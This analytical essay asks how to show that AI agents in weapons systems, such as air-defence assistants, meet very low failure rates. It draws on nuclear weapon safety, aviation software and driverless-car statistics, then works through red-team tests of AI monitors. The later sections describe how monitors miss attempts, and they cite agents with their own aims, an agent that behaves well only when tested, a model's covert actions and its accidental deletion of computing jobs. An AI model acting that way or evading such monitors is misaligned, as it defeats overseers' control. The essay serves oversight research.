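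An optional appendix rates known software defects by how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent a mishap. Suppose testers find that a certain radar pattern makes the agent order a launch at a friendly jet. The risk is High if nothing else would stop the launch, Serious if one safeguard remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three do.

This count is informative only if the safeguards fail independently. Two monitors that run on the same model may miss the same bad launch, and an officer who has learned to trust them may approve it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

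### The required work for a neural network

For conventional software, code analysis means reviewers read the program and use tools to measure how thoroughly the tests exercise it. One demanding measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers of a rule such as "launch if the track is hostile and inside the zone" to show that changing either condition alone can change the outcome.

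A neural network has code too, but most of it multiplies and adds numbers. A single input can exercise nearly all of it, so testers learn very little from complete coverage. Whether the network classifies a track as hostile depends on parameter values set in training, not on written rules that a reviewer could check.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) examined this problem for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They concluded that completing the full level of rigor would probably be impossible for an AI function that could lead to a catastrophic hazard. Existing analysis methods don't work on a trained network, and testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems. They advised programs to give the AI less control, aiming for category 3.

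This is sensible advice because it pushes programs to add independent safeguards, which can be conventional software. But moving to category 3 removes only the code analysis. Engineers would still have to analyse the network's design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what that means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

A program can still field the system if the analysis is incomplete. For software in category 1 or 2 with Catastrophic consequences, the program must document the missing work as a High risk. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal request for someone to accept the risk. For a neural network, the analysis may not be possible even with funding, so accepting the risk could be the only option short of a redesign. Nagy and Sivapragasam used a fictional robot project as a test case and described its program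 manager as "Pressured to meet military requirement; accepts safety risk".

Some engineers have proposed other kinds of evidence for AI. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) recommends that contracts require an AI development plan. Developers would have to justify using AI instead of conventional software and the level of autonomy they give it. They would also document whether a person or conventional software could act as a guard, where the training data came from, and how well the data represent conditions in the field. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a related scheme by Nagy, with 14 tasks that run from requirements to testing.

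Good answers would make a careless design less likely, but they would not establish a failure rate. Training data can cover known aircraft and ordinary radar conditions well yet contain no example of the one-in-a-million case.

Nagy also notes that attacks meant to fool a model do not count as a system safety issue, although they affect confidence in the model. Excluding them fits the standard's definition of a mishap, which covers unintentional harm, and leaves enemy manipulation to security specialists. An agent that pursues its own aim doesn't clearly belong to either safety or security.

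### Attempts to update the standard

The Pentagon has known about these problems for years. In January 2021, Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor, 882F. According to Green, its cover letter said that software safety analysis had assumed software was deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. It also called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality index for AI was unfinished.

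A Pentagon working group then looked for a civilian standard that could replace 882E. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

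In September 2023, the Pentagon issued Change 1, a limited update that added civilian harm to the standard. The action plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. This feature could help an AI monitor, since an interceptor that can destroy itself in flight gives the monitor a few more seconds to catch a mistake.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. If the Air Force decided to keep the standard, it would prepare 882F in increments and then work out what should go into an 882G. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026.

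*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the Army's aviation and missile safety office has meanwhile begun to revise its software regulation for AI, including its criteria for control and rigor. The office expects to certify only AI systems whose decisions people can override.

It also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers take each command a controller can give and work out how it could be unsafe. The air-defence assistant could order a launch at a friendly jet, fail to order one at a real missile, order it too late, or keep guiding an interceptor after the target turns out to be friendly. The method can find hazards that arise even when every component works as specified, so it suits AI well. It does not estimate how often those hazards will occur, and Mutuel considers such methods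 "not a complete solution".

### The 1968 limits on accidental nuclear detonation

Designers of nuclear weapons also need to show that a very rare failure is rare enough, and even one failure would be unacceptable. In some early American bombs, the nuclear material was in a removable capsule, which the crew usually inserted during flight. A bomb that crashed without its capsule could not cause a nuclear explosion. In later weapons, the nuclear material was sealed inside with the high explosive.

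*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes the accidents that followed. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway and caught fire, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination the designers had not anticipated. Crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 scattered radioactive material.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set two limits on the probability of an accidental detonation. In normal storage and operation, it must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per exposure or accident.

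Walske's limits specified what the probabilities applied to, which earlier limits often had not. Officials had spoken of a one-in-a-million risk without saying whether they meant per weapon or per weapon system, or per year or over a service life. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, and the permitted risk could be as high as one in 20,000, depending on the interpretation.

The limits also cover only component malfunctions that happen before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which must arrive before the final steps of arming and firing. For a missile warhead, the signal could be the acceleration of launch. The limits don't cover a launch that someone orders by mistake.

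### How design makes up for missing tests

Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident. This is reassuring but can't confirm Walske's limits. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. Even if each had tested one complete weapon, 32 accidents without a detonation would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of detonation is below about 9% per accident, and that bound is about 90,000 times Walske's limit. Several of the accidents involved weapons without their nuclear capsules, so the evidence is weaker than that.

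The laboratories therefore build the weapons so that an accidental detonation would require several unlikely things to happen together. Metal barriers keep outside energy away from the parts that can set off the explosion. Electrical signals can pass the barriers only through switches called strong links, which are meant to stay locked in an accident. A strong link unlocks only in response to a signal that accidents and ordinary equipment are very unlikely to produce. For example, designers avoid using 440-volt three-phase power as the signal because it is a common commercial supply.

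Enough heat from a fire will destroy any lock, so each weapon also has a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early when heated. The weak link must fail permanently before the strong links become unreliable. Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel padlock to see which melts first.

Suppose each lock has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening when it shouldn't. If there are three locks in a row and they fail independently, the chance that all of them open is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. If an accident destroys one lock, the chance that the other two both open is one in a million. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* reports that Energy Department policy follows the same rule, with two independent safety subsystems for one in a million and three for one in a billion.

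The multiplication makes the testing manageable. According to Wolfgang, a one-in-a-million failure rate for a single system is almost impossible to verify, because the tests would require tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons need. A large programme of component tests can verify a rate of one in 1,000.

The weak point of the argument is then the assumption that the locks fail independently. Suppose that in one accident out of 100,000, a single cause opens both remaining locks. The combined failure rate is then about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit. Testing the locks one at a time would probably not reveal this, because the shared cause accounts for only 1% of each lock's failures. Engineers have to rule out shared causes by studying the design and working out what heat, impact and stray current would do to both locks.

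### Goldsboro, the Drell panel and other objections

The best-known case against trusting such safeguards is the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air after its right wing failed, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One came down by parachute with minor damage, and the other broke apart. The breakup had triggered much of the arming sequence in the bomb with the parachute, as a deliberate drop would have. In a 1969 memo that became public in 2013, Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. He also thought it credible that a short circuit during a breakup could bypass the switch.

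Goldsboro shows how one event can defeat safeguards that look separate on a diagram. Defenders of the weapons can answer that the switch worked and that the bombs were older than Walske's limits. Strong links also address Jones's worry, because a short circuit is very unlikely to produce the signal they require.

But this defence holds only for weapons that have the newer devices. In December 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter, a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee that little more than half of the American stockpile had them.

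The panel also found that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. Faster computers had made three-dimensional calculations possible, and these showed higher risks than the older, simpler ones. Experts had been too confident in a model, and testing the locks would not have revealed the error. The military later retired many older weapons, and in 2012 Wolfgang wrote that every modern weapon in the stockpile followed the new design principles. Even so, the panel's finding is a good reason to treat a calculated one in a million as less certain than a measured one.

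By 1957, military safety analysts had objected that random component failures were a much smaller danger than human error, so a probability based on components alone made weapons look safer than they were. Walske's limits still left out human error. The military addresses human error through separate rules, such as those for handling weapons, and these rules have no comparable one-in-a-billion figure.

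A different complaint is that the standard is too strict. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argued in 1995 that money spent on weapon safety upgrades bought several orders of magnitude less safety than other federal safety spending. It put the risk of death from a nuclear weapons accident at very roughly a millionth of the risk from other accidents. The argument has some force if that estimate is right, but it depends on having a reliable probability for an event that has never happened. Goldsboro and the Drell panel cast doubt on that reliability.

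### Which parts of the argument an AI monitor could use

The case for nuclear safety devices depends on their having few parts. Engineers can trace the paths energy might take to the detonators and block each one with a barrier or a lock. A large language model used as a monitor has billions of parameters and accepts almost any text or data as input, so nobody can list all the ways it might wrongly classify a bad launch as acceptable.

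The physics of the locks is also well understood, despite the surprises of 1990. Engineers can heat a weak link and a strong link in a furnace and measure which fails first. No comparable law predicts which inputs will make a neural network fail, and an enemy, unlike a fire, will search for them. Two AI monitors that each miss 1% of attempted catastrophic actions would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But if half of the attempts that get past one monitor also get past the other, the pair would miss one in 200.

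Finally, a nuclear weapon has a passive safe state. If fire destroys its weak link, the weapon becomes useless, and so safe from accidental detonation, without anyone having to act. Engineers can make an air-defence monitor block every launch when it loses power, but people may then die because nobody intercepts a real missile. Blocking is usually much safer for an agent that plans strikes on an enemy's launchers, because a delayed strike does less immediate harm than a mistaken one, so its monitor could have something close to a passive safe state.

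Designers could still borrow from nuclear weapon design by putting a simple lock between the agent and the launcher. The launcher might have no firing power until it receives a long secret code from a device that the agent's network cannot reach. The device would have few parts, engineers could test it to destruction, and a loss of power would leave the launcher locked. With enough care, engineers might argue that the chance of a launch without the code was below one in a million or even one in a billion.

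The lock would not prevent a launch that someone authorises by mistake, which Walske's limits also leave out. If the agent mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy and an officer enters the code on its advice, the lock opens as designed. The program would still need to know how often the officer, or an AI monitor in the officer's place, wrongly approves a launch.

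## Proof by failure-free operation in aircraft software and driverless cars

The most direct way to find that error rate is to run the agent with its monitor, either an officer or a program, and count the bad launches that get through. If there are none, a short formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result. Showing that the rate is very low would take more tests than anyone can run. Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago, and driverless-car companies did more recently, even though they can collect data far more easily than an army at war.

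### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each of n independent tests with probability p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings the chance of a clean run down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of the left side is close to −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure. Claiming a failure rate below p requires about 3/p such tests.

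| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free tests needed | Time for the air-defence fleet to take that many actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 actions | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million actions | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1-in-a-million chance per day, whole fleet | 3 billion | 8,200 years |
| 1-in-a-million chance in ten years, whole fleet | 11 trillion | 30 million years |

Raising the confidence level to 99% requires about 50% more tests. A single failure has a similar effect, because it raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testers would then need 4.7 million tests, instead of 3 million, to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

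A good system can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate were exactly one in a million, it would have a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. A system with a tenth of that failure rate would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once. To have a good chance of passing, the developer has to build a system much safer than the claim requires and then pay for the tests.

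### What the rule assumes

The rule of three works only if the tests represent real use and are independent of each other, the system stays the same, and someone can tell whether each outcome was a failure.

To represent real use, tests must sample situations in the proportions the system will meet in service. Suppose massed attacks account for 1% of the fleet's real actions and the tests include none. The agent could fail in every massed attack, so its overall failure rate could be as high as one in 100, however many tests it passes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that engineers cannot apply a reliability measured in one environment to another, because they have no way to measure how demanding each environment is.

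Tests may not be independent when testers produce cases in bulk. They might take 3,000 recorded radar scenes and make 1,000 slight variations of each. If the agent responds the same way to every variation of a scene, the 3 million results count as only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound is one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. Strictly, a repaired system is a different system, so the count of failure-free operation restarts from zero after every fix.

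The last assumption is that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Testers can easily recognise a launch at a friendly jet as a failure when they know what the jet was, but they will find it much harder to judge an assignment of interceptors that looks reasonable but leaves a base exposed to the next wave of missiles.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

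Civil aviation authorities ask that catastrophic failure conditions, which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this limit, a system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

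Under the rule of three, the target requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software against a somewhat stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met it would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that test budgets rarely cover more than ten.

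Developers can also find faults, fix them and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Assuming that this trend would continue perfectly, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

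Faults take longer to find as testing goes on, because testing tends to expose the most frequent ones first. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

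### How little a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If the air-defence fleet got through its first year without a disaster, this formula would give it a 10% chance of getting through the next nine. After 10,000 clean test actions, its chance of going ten years without a disaster would be about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the testers would need 190 years' worth of clean actions.

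These odds are for an observer who starts in complete ignorance, and nobody would field a weapon on that basis. Engineers have other evidence, such as design reviews and experience with similar products, which can raise the odds. But Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer can't conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours without essentially believing it before the test begins.

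### Redundant software and shared mistakes

Aircraft designers protect against hardware failures by installing several copies of a part. Some engineers proposed a similar approach for software, in which separate teams would write different versions of a program and the system would follow the majority. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, as with the locks in a nuclear weapon.

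John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too, even if the teams worked separately. The same would probably apply to an agent and an AI monitor reading the same ambiguous radar track.

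Testing may not reveal in time that software versions tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. They might take this as proof of independence and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

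### How regulators certify aircraft software anyway

Regulators approve aircraft software mainly by looking at how it was developed. DO-178B, the industry standard for airborne software, and its successor DO-178C require more design work, reviews, testing and documentation for software whose failure would have worse consequences. The committee behind DO-178B examined methods for estimating the probability of software errors and concluded that it could not trust their results at the level required, so it set no numerical limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar passage from DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data for the same reason. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to failures such as broken hardware, while for software, regulators rely on good development practice instead of a numerical target.

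Regulators and designers also rely on architecture. Designers isolate critical functions in simple subsystems and keep safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. British nuclear regulators went further in 1991 with draft guidance that plant assessors could not assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers believed. A plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety mechanism. The Pentagon could apply a similar cap to AI monitors to stop programs from claiming miss rates that nobody had measured.

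Littlewood and Strigini criticize the aviation approach. In their paraphrase, regulators require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification" instead. They calculate that if a development method has met the target on all n previous projects, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that it meets the target on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%, which leaves an uncomfortable 8% chance of missing the target. For most methods, nobody has even established that the earlier projects succeeded.

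Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, but *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics and electrical systems, admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

Defenders of the standards use the same mathematics to argue that the committee was right not to ask for a rate of one in a billion, since nobody can demonstrate it. Some engineers go further and think that assigning any probability to design faults invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that the two sides cannot settle which practices are better without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They found it astonishing that specialists still disagreed about what compliance with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, implies about a system's reliability.

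Littlewood and Strigini thought that measurement was sometimes possible. They rejected a single numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are very different from an air traffic control network. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If so, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

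The best argument for aviation's approach is probably that some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. But people learn this only after many copies have been in use for a long time, and even then the record can be misleading. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Designers of weapons-connected agents could copy aviation's architecture of simple, separate safeguards, but they could rely much less on good practice as evidence of reliability. Reviewers cannot inspect a neural network as they would ordinary code, and a new model may replace the old one entirely, whereas aircraft designers prefer small changes.

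### Driverless cars

In 2016, driverless cars looked like another case in which testing could never be enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American traffic death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. When the report came out, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

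That calculation was the easy one, because it assumed that nobody would die. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Having an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

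Other harms are easier to measure because they happen more often. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would have been enough to match the human rate.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for minor injury crashes that people never report. On this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, or 841 fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out to about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

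Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, but outside researchers have reached similar results on a smaller sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police. Its president said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, and that the overall advantage was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, on a small sample. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the institute's total sample at 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

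The evidence on injuries is therefore strong, at least for the streets where the cars operate. Quartz (2026) reports that these are pre-mapped urban roads, which analysts see as a limitation.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and Clubic reports that its cars have not driven far enough to separate the two. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the news site Tucson.com, describes a fatal crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off.

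At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance. With no deaths, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would have been about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national rate. With one death, it is about 1.7. The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, and the robotaxi did not obviously cause the motorcyclist's crash. Even so, a count of one or two deaths cannot show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that they kill fewer, because many fatal crashes could easily have injured someone instead.

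The bound also treats several years of changing software as one system. One researcher argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, that it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to the confidence a developer had before the cars went on the road. He adds that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

### Why war supplies less evidence

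Waymo gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that its cars were ready. An armed force could also deploy its air-defence assistants and learn from experience, but much more slowly.

Real engagements are too few to provide this proof. Even at the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, which few wars sustain, 3 million strikes would take 24 years. An enemy that loses drones to one defence will also try different drones, decoys or jamming, so last year's attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. Frequent updates leave even fewer engagements for judging each version, as in the earlier example of a new model every month.

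Outcomes are also harder to judge. After a car crash, police write a report and both vehicles are usually still there to examine. After an interception, the wreckage may lie in the sea or behind enemy lines, and nobody may ever learn whether the target was hostile. There is also no equivalent of the police records that let Waymo compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The military would have to know how many bad launches officers miss before it could show that an AI monitor misses fewer.

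Armed forces also have reasons to accept weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated technology to protect against the enemy, even though guarding against the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. For example, an untested interceptor may be better than none when missiles are incoming.

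Peacetime testing could supply some of the missing evidence. The military could connect the assistants to live radar with their launch tools disabled and record what they would have done. Airliners usually identify themselves, so testers could check millions of decisions against known answers. After 3 million decisions without a simulated launch at an airliner, they could claim a rate of mistaken launches below one in a million decisions for ordinary peacetime traffic. They could not extend that claim to conditions in which the enemy is jamming the radar and friendly aircraft have switched off their transponders.

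### Whether simulation can supply the missing tests

Engineers could simulate that night as often as they like. If the agent took ten seconds per decision, 1,000 copies could make 3 million decisions in about eight hours. A million copies could run the 11 trillion tests for the strictest tolerance in about three and a half years, which would be very expensive but no longer absurd.

Butler and Finelli anticipated part of this argument when they calculated that a system receiving one input a day could meet their target with about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. This did not help with flight controls, which process at least ten inputs every second. An air-defence assistant makes far fewer decisions, so it is closer to the one-input-a-day case, although a large model needs much longer than a tenth of a second per decision.

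By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the doubt is then about the software that runs the tests and the method that decides whether each answer is right. Simulation makes some of the judging easier because the engineers know what they put in the scene, such as a friendly jet.

How well the simulator matches reality is the larger problem. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes a cautious way to handle a doubtful assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Applied to a simulator, this gives

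real failure rate ≤ share of real actions the simulator gets wrong + failure rate in the simulator

If the simulator misrepresents one real action in 100,000, even trillions of clean runs cannot bring the limit below one in 100,000. The engineers would have to show that the simulator misrepresents very few actions, which they can do only by comparing it with real events. The rule of three applies to that comparison too, so to show that the simulator gets fewer than one real action in a million wrong, they would have to check 3 million real actions and find no mismatch.

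The assumption behind this limit is pessimistic, since an agent might handle many unfamiliar situations well. With a good simulator, the true failure rate could be far below the limit. But nobody would know how far below, and an enemy would look for the situations the engineers had left out.

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as a supplement to road tests, and a weapons program would probably benefit most from using it to find failures. A single launch at a friendly jet in a realistic scene would reveal a dangerous fault, and red teams can search for such scenes instead of waiting for them to arise by chance. A simulation that finds no failures is harder to interpret, particularly for an agent built on a large language model. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only in the simulator, and running the same tests a billion more times would not reveal that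 its behavior changes outside it.

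## Red-team tests of a monitor, worked through with numbers

Testers can avoid part of this problem with a red-team evaluation, in which they assume that the agent may try to cause harm, produce such attempts on purpose and count how many the monitor stops. This measures the miss rate, but a claim about the whole system also needs the attempt rate, which the evaluation does not measure.

### How the test works

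For the air-defence fleet, testers would start with a list of catastrophic actions, such as a launch at a friendly jet or an order to hold fire while a missile approaches a base. They would then produce many attempts at each one in a simulator with no live launchers. People would write some, and a model told to misbehave would produce others. The monitor would receive these attempts mixed in with ordinary actions, with the same information it has in service.

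Many AI monitors score each action for how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Testers set the threshold according to how many alarms reviewers can handle. If the fleet's officers can check ten a day, the testers run the monitor on a large sample of harmless actions and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. They fix the threshold there before running the attempts, because lowering it afterwards to flag more actions could make almost any monitor look good.

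An attempt counts as stopped only if the alarm leads someone or something to block the action in time. A test that only counts alarms doesn't measure how the officer responds to them.

AI companies already use this division between attempts and misses. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for Anthropic's previous models. The rating is in words, so nobody can compare it with a tolerance of one in a million.

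### A thousand attempts, all stopped

Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts and the monitor stops every one. By the rule of three, its miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the fleet's tolerance is one unmonitored catastrophic action per million actions, the attempt rate must satisfy

attempt rate ≤ 0.000001 / 0.003 ≈ 1 in 3,000

For the fleet, that is one attempt every three days. The test cannot show whether the agent stays below this limit, because the testers ordered every attempt.

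The number of red-team attempts that a program needs depends heavily on the attempt rate it assumes.

| Attempt rate | Attempts across the fleet | Highest acceptable miss rate | Red-team attempts needed, all stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 actions | 10 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 actions | One every 3 days | 0.3% | 1,000 |
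| 1 in 10,000 actions | One every 10 days | 1% | 300 |
| 1 in a million actions | One every 2.7 years | 100% | None |

Measuring the attempt rate seems easy. If testers watched the agent take 9,000 realistic actions and saw no attempts, they could claim a rate below 1 in 3,000. The fleet takes that many actions in nine days. Adding the 1,000 red-team attempts brings the total to 10,000 tests, while testing the agent and monitor together would require 3 million. Multiplying the two upper bounds is somewhat cautious, since both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once.

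The saving is real if the agent attempts catastrophic actions at a steady rate, as it might through honest errors in ordinary traffic. But an enemy who can manipulate the agent controls how often it makes these attempts. During a raid, every action could be one, and the top row of the table would then apply. An agent with an aim of its own might make no attempts in nine days of testing and several in its first week of war.

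Such a test cannot come close to showing that the fleet meets the strictest tolerance, a one-in-a-million chance of any disaster in ten years. With a miss rate of 0.3%, the expected number of attempts over the fleet's service life would have to be at most 1/3,000. Nine thousand clean actions would be compatible with about 1,200 attempts over that time.

### What a stricter threshold costs

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fleet produces ten false alarms a day. Lowering the threshold catches more attempts but also flags more harmless actions. The number of extra false alarms for each extra attempt caught depends on how far apart the scores of attempts and harmless actions are. This example assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold that flags 1% of harmless actions misses 1% of attempts.

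| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Attempts missed | Review time at five minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.9% | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 50 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 0.04% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 500 | 0.0002% | 42 hours |

This monitor would have to flag half of everything the fleet does to get its miss rate close to one in a million. The bell curves probably also overstate its performance, because some real attempts will look completely ordinary, and lowering the threshold does little to catch those.

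The officers who review alarms also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear one real attempt in 20, and the monitor misses 1% of attempts, the two together miss about 6%. The stricter threshold, with 100 alarms a day, lowers that total only to 5%. If the extra alarms make the officers careless, so that they clear one real attempt in ten, the total rises to 10%, and the fleet is less safe than it was with the looser threshold.

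Daily averages also don't show the worst moments. If a massed attack prompts 300 agent actions in five minutes, a 1% false-alarm rate means three false alarms and a 10% rate means 30. Officers could not give each of the 30 more than a few seconds, and a delayed launch against a real missile may come too late. The false-alarm rate would probably rise too, because testers set the threshold on quiet days, which look unlike a massed attack.

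AI companies face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic at first used a monitor that judged Mythos Preview's actions without reasoning about them, then switched to one that reasons first. The share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The share of successful covert actions that it caught rose from 70% to 93% in one test, but the newer monitor did slightly worse on two others.

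No team could read 1% of a large company's AI traffic, so a second filter removes 95% of the flags, and researchers review about 50 records a week by hand. This filter also misses cases. When Anthropic mixed five red-team records into a day's traffic, the filter forwarded four. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the filter concentrates on other risks.

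At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, false alarms determine when anyone is on call. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026, reports that only alerts from the company's most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour, while alerts from most other traffic wait for working hours. The monitoring also costs money, because it adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

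### Why assume that the agent is hostile

Red-team tests are much faster than waiting for failures. If an agent attempts a catastrophic action once in 10,000 actions, the fleet's monitor would take 27 years to encounter 1,000 real attempts. A red team could produce that many in days and repeat the test after every update.

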